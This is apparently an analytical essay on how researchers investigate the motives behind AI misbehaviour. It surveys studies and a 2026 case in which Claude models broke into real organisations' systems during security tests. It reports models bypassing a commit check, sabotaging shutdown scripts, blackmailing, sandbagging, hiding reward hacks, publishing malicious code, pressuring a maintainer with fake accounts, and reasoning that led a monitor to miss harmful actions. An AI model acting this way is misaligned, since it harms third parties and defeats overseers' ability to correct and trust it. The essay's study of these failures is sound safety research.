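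Removing the ethically troubling content reduced the whistleblowing rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible motives together. Some motives had a clear effect only after others were removed. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance, but it reduced the rate from 19% to 3% when most of the other motives had already been removed.

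The recipient of the email also mattered. The model blew the whistle in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% when writing to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model concerned only with ethics should have been at least as willing to tell the regulator as the board. The researchers conclude that the recipient's financial stake affected the decision. This fits the pattern, but the board is also inside the company, so telling it is a smaller step than telling a regulator.

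### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

In one of the six tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the same company, had to add an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data) to a software library. It then had to commit a small file, which means saving it to the project's history. The library already contained many type errors, so the check blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

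The model's reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested laziness. It also included rationalisations, such as the claim that its own approach was more proper than the user's. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises the simplest of the tests.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | The fewer errors there are to fix, the rarer the workarounds | The rate fell smoothly |
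| It mistakenly thinks it should leave the errors | When asked about the task in the third person, it sometimes says to leave them | It never did |
| It knows the developer would disapprove | After a workaround, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss it | It didn't |

The verdict was real laziness, with no substantial evidence of misalignment. The post qualifies the second finding, since the model may have suspected a test, found the choice of review confusing, or been unwilling to cover up its work even though it knew the work was wrong.

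The last possibility is serious because the review test measures concealment, while the definition of misalignment concerns knowledge. An agent can knowingly break a rule and say so. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports this behavior in Kimi K3, a later model from the same company. In coding tasks where one test contradicted the specification, Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 episodes by rewriting its solution to pass that test. In 70 of the 83, it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test, so it would probably also have passed a test for cover-ups.

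If the model says that the errors should be fixed when it judges the task in the third person, it had no general belief that leaving them was right, but it also had what it needed to realise that the workaround was wrong. The evidence for laziness is good, since the number of errors affected the rate as predicted. It is still unclear whether the model also knew that it was going against the user.

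### Models that resisted being shut down

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated a similar setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On the third request, it learned that the next request would shut down the machine, so it couldn't both carry on as instructed and submit its answers.

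| Version of the task (1,000 episodes each) | Episodes in which the model immediately made the next request |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Warning that allowing the shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

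This measure of compliance is strict, and many of the failures were harmless, such as saving results or submitting early, though in a few the model tried to disable or rename the shutdown script. Whenever the model failed to comply despite the simple warning, it mentioned in its reasoning the need to finish the task or save its progress. The prompt that produced 100% compliance also told the model to keep making requests, because it had sometimes stopped calling tools, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. That clarification may account for some of the improvement. The same instructions ended the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 episodes each.

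The fourth row of the table is better evidence against a survival motive than the third. A model may obey a clearer order because it gives orders a lot of weight, but if it resists in order to survive, it should resist more when the threat is greater. This evidence is weaker if the model didn't believe the threat. In 89% of the failures after the simple warning, the model considered in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

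In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade made the instruction to allow shutdown increasingly forceful, even saying that it should override literally any other instruction. This reduced the resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't always end it. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own setup, they also worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and again found that wording mattered. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing instructions.

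Both groups connect the resistance to the unfinished task, but people disagree about how worrying that is. A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's post argues that the model recognised that staying on would help it achieve its goal, and complied only because it gave explicit instructions more weight. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, so the critic expects such reasoning to become more common as models take on longer tasks. One of the investigators replied that instruction-following and a narrow inference about this task are enough to explain the results. The results don't rule out a general drive to stay on, but they provide little evidence for one.

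In Davidson's terms, the two largely agree on the reason the model acted on, which was to finish its task. They disagree about whether a model that acts on this reason in one environment will resist its operators in others, which an experiment in a single environment can't show.

### Blackmail and an instruction about goals

The blackmail also looks like self-preservation in the scenario from the steering experiments, where a company is about to replace the model. In the version that Macar and colleagues adapted, the model is told to analyse its situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals".

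*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which removing this kind of instruction cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. By the same arithmetic as for the video cache, the blackmail depended on the instruction in at least 68 of every 86 blackmail runs, or 79%, so the instruction was clearly a cause. But it may have worked by drawing the model's attention to the threat to its own future, and self-preservation could then still have been the reason for the blackmail in those runs. The blackmail that remained in 18% of runs without the instruction also needs an explanation.

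Macar and colleagues looked at self-preservation more directly, in four open reasoning models. From each model, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and resampled each sentence 100 times. It usually took only one to four attempts to remove the idea in sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" and keep it out of the rest of the reasoning. Removing it changed the distribution of outcomes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For two equally likely outcomes, this would be a change of two to four percentage points.

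Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are rationalisations, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan. This is a reasonable reading of the sentences, but removing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove the motive. The model could still read that the company was about to wipe it, and a preference for avoiding this could have shaped the plan without being written down. They describe the result as a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether models act to preserve themselves. Blackmail has become a less useful test of current Claude models, because Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its original blackmail scenarios.

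### The risk of explaining misbehaviour away

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes ten cases that looked alarming but turned out to have benign explanations, including the blackmail and shutdown cases. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after researchers planted defamatory articles about Anthropic in the real ones. It apparently took the articles for an attempt to manipulate it and followed its training to ignore such attempts. The post selected these cases for their benign explanations, so they don't show how often worrying behaviour is benign.

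Some of the explanations are also less well supported than others. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a general prompt for solving maths problems, but often copied in the answers to the practice questions. It stopped when the harness made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post concludes that the model had shown poor judgement and wasn't reward hacking. But a regular reminder might also stop a model that had known all along what it was doing.

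A dispute over sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, shows how such an explanation can be overstated. The test's documentation said that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% in arithmetic and would make it unlearn the subject. DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, often took this as an instruction to score low. *Why did my model do that* describes edits meant to remove the confusion without telling the model to do its best. One was a note in the project's change history saying that models weren't supposed to see the threshold. The edits ended the sandbagging in R1 and OpenAI's o3, and the post concluded that ambiguous instructions fully explained it in both models.

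A commenter who had co-written an earlier study of o3 objected. In that study's data, o3 sandbagged when a high score would lead to unlearning or no deployment, but not when it would have other consequences. The researchers had suggested that mentioning deployment caused the confusion, but the pattern held even with prompts that didn't mention it. The researchers accepted that the data answered their objection. They had already said they regretted how they had worded their conclusion about o3, but they remained confident about R1.

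The critic also argued that some combination of edits can almost always make misbehaviour disappear. The researchers replied that they had designed the edits for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, rather than searching for a combination that worked. This answers the charge of cherry-picking well, but a successful edit still shows only that the behaviour depends on something the edit changed. The earlier study's test is more informative because it varied what the suspected motive was about. If o3 were merely confused about what the user wanted, it's hard to see why its confusion would be limited to deployment and unlearning.

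*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes testing how well these methods work on a misaligned model by applying them to pairs of models that do the same harmful thing for different reasons. In one early attempt, both models had to pay back a friend, and both sent the money to the wrong address. One deliberately used a lookalike address with a single letter changed. The other used the wrong address because the researchers had edited its context to make that address appear to be the friend's. A good investigation should find that only the first model misdirected the money on purpose.

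### How far to trust stated reasons

All these investigations rely on what models write about their own actions. A model's general statements about what it would do seem to be poor evidence of what it will do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* first gave models written dilemmas and then real coding tasks. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in 69% of the coding episodes. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut twice in the dilemmas and cheated in all 120 episodes. Across 21 combinations of model and level of pressure, the rank correlation between stated willingness and cheating was 0.08. With so few combinations, the study could have missed a moderate relation, but its results don't support using the dilemmas to predict behaviour.

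Reasoning written during the action is closer to the decision, but it can also leave out what drove that decision. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small Gemma model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model answered 98% of the questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but its invented reasoning never mentioned a hint. Because they trained the model to do this, the result shows that such concealment is possible, but not that it is common.

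*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained models on coding tasks that they could cheat on. The training didn't reward concealment, but the models often hid or disguised the cheating in their reasoning. When the prompt discouraged reward hacking, one model correctly identified the tricks as hacks and then described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

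A model's account can also depend on how the investigator asks. In another task from *Why did my model do that*, Kimi K2 Thinking could cheat by reading a file containing a secret number. A commenter on the post points out that the model called reading the file legitimate 80% of the time when researchers continued the run and asked about its own action, but never when they presented the same run as someone else's. It may have been rationalising, or it may have lost track of the rule while acting and noticed it only when judging the run as someone else's. In either case, its third-person answer about the type errors is uncertain evidence of what it took to be right while working.

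In the whistleblowing case, Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once when justifying its tool calls. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, but ethics wasn't the reason the model cited most often, so an auditor who ranked the causes by how often the model cited them would have got the order wrong.

The text is still useful, because an unstated influence can leave traces in it. In Macar and colleagues' experiment with hints, the word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning" because they think the model is reasoning genuinely but with a bias, rather than defending an answer it has already chosen.

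They found a similar pattern when a model screened job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They estimated that differences in which kinds of sentences appeared in the chains of thought accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on decisions when comparing names typical of Black women and white men. This estimate is correlational, and the pattern was statistically significant for only five of the eight applications. But the result suggests that investigators can learn from comparing many chains of thought even when none states the cause.

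### Do models have motives?

All of this assumes that the model had a motive. But a model may hold a belief at one token and not at another, or produce text under influences unrelated to the assistant character it is playing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises these possibilities and asks whether blackmail by Claude should lead us to think that the model is broadly unethical.

The commenter who pointed out the 80% figure also objects that the context selects one of many patterns of behaviour, and that there may be no fixed motive behind them. In the secret-number task, the first few paragraphs of reasoning largely determined whether a run ended in cheating. From then on, the cheating rate was about 80% in some runs and close to zero in others, although the model and the task were the same. In another example, DeepSeek R1 had to decide whether to be honest about tampering with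 an evaluation. It deceived in 46.9% of runs when a previous instance of itself had done the tampering, but in 7.4% when a whistleblowing developer had. The researchers say that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier behaviour. The commenter replies that this depended heavily on cues in the prompt, such as the earlier instance's hope that R1 would understand.

The post's reply depends on its modest definition of a motive, as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we attribute beliefs and desires to a system because this lets us predict what it will do. On this definition, a model can have a motive whether or not it has a unified self. "Avoids effort" counts as a motive for Kimi K2 Thinking because it correctly predicted what would happen when the researchers reduced the number of errors.

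This makes motives testable. If "wants to be consistent with itself" predicts R1's behaviour only when the prompt contains a particular sentence, it does little more than redescribe the experiment. Prediction alone doesn't satisfy Davidson either. The most important predictions are about what happens when someone changes the supposed reason and keeps everything else the same.

If no simple factor predicts the audit-log agent's deletions, the company can still list the conditions under which they happen and guard against those. But it would have little basis for predicting how the agent will behave in untested conditions.

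## A worked investigation: the Claude intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Its first explanation relied largely on what the models had written about their situation. By September, the company had also read the activations of two of the models and rerun parts of the transcripts under altered conditions, and it changed its account of why the models had carried on.

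### From false belief to biased reasoning

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden information. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which a model entered real systems. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the last run, an internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for alternatives and broke into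 an unrelated company's application.

Anthropic argued that the prompt had led the models to mistake the real systems for parts of the exercise, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models' reasoning seemed to support this. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet must be simulated, because it didn't recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates and because the systems gave the year as 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped after realising its target was real, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately.

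At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the internet was real. In its full assessment, published on 9 September, Anthropic said that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing. It also acknowledged that its July report had been too confident about the models' beliefs, because the only evidence for those beliefs was the models' own statements.

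The July explanation implies that if Mythos 5 had realised the internet was real, it would not have published the package. The original transcript isn't enough to test this, because it records only what happened when the model kept writing that the internet was simulated.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it could recognise

Mythos 5 repeated this throughout a run of 1,881 actions. It described the many real websites it found as an elaborate simulation, and it took the security scanners that installed its package for scripted actors. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even though its plan led it to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is an unlikely part of a security exercise.

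To find out whether the model was able to recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run by itself. They judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original reasoning, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. (Three is 0.2% of 1,881, so these percentages presumably cover only some of the actions.)

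The two figures measure slightly different things, because the fresh instances had to answer a question about each output, while the agent commented on realism only when it happened to. The fresh instances also hadn't been told that there was no internet access. A model with that information should need more evidence to conclude that the internet is real. Suppose it starts with a 99% probability that the internet is simulated, and each realistic output is twice as likely if the internet is real as if it is simulated. Seven independent outputs of this kind would move the odds from 99 to 1 against the internet being real to 128 to 99 in favour. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven. They weren't independent, since a simulation that can fake one website can probably fake others, but the prompt still explains the early misreadings better than the later ones.

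Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

| Point in the run (approximate) | Answers that acknowledged possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Just after it committed to publishing the package (action 70) | 88% at the peak |
| Up to action 170 | 60% |
| Action 250 | 15% |
| From the first compaction (action 870) through publication (action 1400) | Near zero |
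| After the second compaction (action 1690) | 40%, later 30% |

A compaction replaces the earlier part of a long transcript with a summary. The model acknowledged possible harm most often when it chose its plan and least often while carrying it out, although the evidence that it was on the real internet had grown in between. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 may have knowingly taken actions that could be harmful. But asking a model about real systems can make it consider something it had not considered when it acted, so the 88% is better evidence of what the model could have realised than of what it had in mind.

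The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. It did so slightly less often just after dangerous actions (13%) than after other actions (17%), but this difference may be due to chance. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that the target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%.

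Anthropic argues that when answers contradict each other, at least one of them can't be an honest report of what the model believes. This assumes the model had a settled belief to report, but it may instead have produced a new estimate each time, influenced by what was convenient in the conversation. Either way, the answers are poor evidence that the model held a sincere and stable false belief, as in the July explanation.

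### Readings of "this is real"

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. Natural language autoencoders turn activations into text. The simpler template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a collection of texts.

In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the T-lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model's text explicitly referred to the environment as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions contained a signal that "this is real", although there was no doubt about the simulation in the surrounding text. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA description was of a real one that had loaded.

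Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own, because NLAs can invent things and the T-lens gives only scores for single words. Anthropic says the results weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

Even this may be too strong for the 19%. Anthropic reports a control for the T-lens but no comparison rate for the NLA, such as how often it writes "real" when a model is using a simulated website. The 19% could also arise without any hidden doubt in the agent. The pages were real and their contents were in the model's context, so the activations could carry the details that led fresh instances to judge most of the outputs to be real. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it reads, so it could pick up the same details and infer "this is real" even if the agent had not.

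Even if the agent did encode that the internet was real, it is unclear whether this affected its actions, because Anthropic reports no experiment in which it strengthened or suppressed the signal and measured what the model did next. The readings support at most the weakest of the four claims about the audit log, that the information was encoded.

Other NLA descriptions seemed to show the model making excuses. When Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions by saying that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated, the descriptions of 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) repeatedly contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these phrases could simply describe the text, since the model was arguing in its answer that the environment was simulated, and the model would probably have continued afterwards.

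A similar signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the internal research model said that it would not attack a real target and then continued anyway. Answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped contained no reliable signal, but this control may be too small to show a difference. The model did not continue after only 15 of the 225 answers to this question that rejected attacking a real target. If the control consisted of these 15, and the true rate was the same 10 in 210, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no signal in any of them.

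### Changing the evidence in front of Mythos 5

The reruns bear more directly on the July explanation. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at action 58, when it was exploring the systems it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers edited the preceding output, or added a new one, so that the internet looked more clearly real or more clearly simulated. They then let the model continue for five turns.

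At action 67, evidence of realism increased how often the model said that the target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. The share of reruns in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed near 45%. At action 58, the model acted outside its sandbox in 74% to 89% of reruns across the conditions, and the evidence had no significant effect. In one rerun, the model said it seemed to be looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

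If the simplest form of the July explanation were right, a model that had started to say its target might be real should have become more careful. But a model can mention a possibility without expressing much doubt. When the researchers asked at the end of the reruns whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, only 17% of answers acknowledged that they might after evidence of realism, compared with 10% without it and 3% after evidence of a simulation. The margins of error were wide. The edits therefore changed what the model wrote about the environment much more than what it said about the consequences, and it may have remained fairly confident that nobody would be harmed.

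A blunter edit did change the model's actions. The researchers added a line to the output saying that the host was live on the public internet, not an emulated service or a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Reminders about the task had a strong effect that soon faded. Near the points where the model took harmful actions, the researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

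| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it contributed to the biased reading of new evidence. The reminder caused the model to stop, but the reason for the decline is less clear. The model may give less weight to older messages. Also, when the reminder came three turns earlier, the transcript already showed the model ignoring it, and the model may have continued that pattern. Filling the gap with harmless text of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

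The reruns bear on four explanations of what Mythos 5 did.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It sincerely took the internet to be simulated | Convincing evidence of realism stops it | Suggestive evidence did not, but an explicit statement did |
| It knew that the internet was real and didn't care | An explicit statement makes no difference | The model abandoned its original route |
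| It favoured any interpretation that let it continue | It admits doubt but continues until no such interpretation is left | It did, and then sometimes looked for a simulated route |
| It was continuing what it had started | Evidence has more effect before the first harmful action | Evidence had no clear effect at action 58 either |

Complete indifference is hard to reconcile with the effect of the explicit statement. The third explanation fits best, perhaps combined with momentum later in the run. A sincere but very stubborn belief would produce many of the same results, and the reruns can't rule it out because they changed the evidence without measuring the belief directly. The evidence against such a belief comes mainly from the fresh instances and the shifting answers. The further claim that Mythos 5 privately knew better rests on self-reports and the activation readings.

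Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about resampling and interpretability. However, the reruns are more direct evidence of what would have stopped the model. Language models graded most of the results, so Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, where a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

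The model's account of its situation also misled a monitor. An existing Anthropic system that reviews transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the user messages, tool calls and results, the system flagged about 50%. Nothing else changed, so the model's reasoning had led the monitor to classify the activity as acceptable.

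### A model that stopped and a model that thought it had permission

The internal research model seemed to have behaved better. After its target shut down, it used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, and reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns of this period. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a fresh instance judged that 66% did. It later came across a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

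In July, this looked like a sign of progress. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

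| Change at the point where the model had stopped | Reruns in which it backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Real company's details replaced with obviously fake ones | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the situation is real | 100% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the internet is simulated | 0% |

The last two rows show that what the model wrote about its surroundings could control what it did next. They don't show how often the model would write either sentence on its own, and the neutral opening suggests that inserting text itself has some effect. The real company's name mattered, but it usually wasn't enough.

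Anthropic also changed the instructions so that the research model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then quit in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone, and in 40% of reruns within ten turns of the point where it had been debating whether the internet was real. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence of the real internet, it never attacked the real targets and always looked for simulated ones instead. These results suggest that the lack of a way to quit and the drive to finish both contributed to the intrusion.

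Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that it had found a real website with real users, so a false belief about simulation can't explain what it did. When asked at various points during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. Its usual explanation was that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company. Anthropic tested both beliefs by adding information to the transcript.

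| Addition | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Banner on the system saying that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| User message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as expected if the model already accepted this. The banner cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the system at all from about 69% to 23%. By the arithmetic used for the video cache, a banner would have prevented the contact in at least two thirds of the reruns in which the model touched the system without one. The banner is a better test of the belief about permission than the user message, because a model may obey a direct order whatever it believed before.

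The model did not seem to have examined this belief. Questions about ownership or permission appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always acknowledged that it had none, though such a pointed question may have suggested the answer.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and has received only a preliminary assessment. After accidentally making its target unreachable, the model tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. It never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, though it nearly always treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Although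 all four models attacked real systems, an edit that stopped one of them might not have affected another.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident from one of its own security tests. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had enabled internet access deliberately, so an accidental connection can't explain this incident. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

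When the incident became public, the institute was more cautious than Anthropic had been in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* quotes the institute's researchers as not yet sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then examined this question in detail in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, compacted it into a summary and added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In one set of reruns, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator providing the tool results. In another, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

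After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every rerun, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns. With so few reruns, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that this would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

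This agrees with Anthropic's finding that evidence can change what Mythos 5 says without changing what it does. However, a single explicit line stopped the original route in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 edits had no effect here. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary of earlier work, and Anthropic's reminders also became less effective with distance. The edited summary also still contained material that contradicted the edits. In one of the three attacks that went ahead despite the warning, the model reasoned about the contradictions.

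Järviniemi and colleagues also conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning. They compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, and Mythos 5 inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use Claude have such files too. All the invalid arguments they observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

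That last observation is weaker than it looks. The maintainer was real, so bad arguments would tend to favour the wrong answer, "simulated", even if the model had no preference. A better test would include simulated targets and check whether the invalid arguments still favour continuing. The comparison between models is more informative. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Claude models did, which suggests that lack of ability wasn't the reason.

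### Newer models and the search for a cause in training

Later Claude models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the incidents. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs of a security exercise whose only solution lay outside its scope, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate set of 100 scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%.

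It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. The newer models recognised AISI's scenarios as alignment tests much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently credit the improvement to alignment. A simulation also makes harmful actions harder to interpret. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

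To find out why Mythos 5 behaved this way, Anthropic searched the model's training data. It found mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut obeyed the letter of the rules, in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated. Most of these were computer-use tasks, some of which couldn't be solved the intended way. The model was right that these environments were simulated, but it may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. The falling rates suggest that training wasn't consistently rewarding biased reasoning in general, but they are weaker evidence about the severe form, which did not appear in training at all.

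The evidence about what might have reduced the problem is stronger. Anthropic had developed training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and that rewarded the model only for accepting this. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and one without, and released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. Later, it took a checkpoint from midway through training and trained a copy of it on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the copy about 2.8. Anthropic now thinks leaving these tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

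This is an intervention on training, so it supports a causal claim that the training data alone could not. But the claim is only that Mythos 5's training lacked something that reduces biased reasoning. Just as a drug can lower a fever without showing what caused it, the copy's lower score doesn't show where Mythos 5's biased reasoning came from.

Anthropic also suspects reward hacking. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, and the model became willing to take harmful actions to complete its tasks. In a simplified simulation of another company's incident, this model attacked outside systems in 38% of runs. Anthropic found that none of eight production models, including Mythos 5, did so. Reward hacking can therefore produce reckless behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish that it produced the behaviour in July.

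AISI's researchers lacked the information about training needed to test such hypotheses. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, may be able to go further, because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR doesn't appear to have published findings on either set of incidents yet. Its October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is a separate and fairly light review based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August.

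## How often a reading of internal states is taken for a cause

When Anthropic revised its account of the intrusions, it corrected a causal explanation that had gone beyond the evidence. Nobody knows how common such explanations are. Finding out would require a defined set of published claims, a rule for deciding which use causal wording, and a check of the evidence behind each. Two surveys of research papers come close to doing this. No published survey appears to cover system cards, the documents in which AI companies report their tests of a new model, although a mistaken explanation there could affect how a company uses the model.

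Even a good count would measure overstatement rather than error, because a claim can go beyond its evidence and still be true.

### Two surveys of causal wording

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They placed each claim on Pearl's causal hierarchy twice, once for what the method could establish and once for what the paper asserted. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded more strongly than their evidence supported (95% interval 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement.

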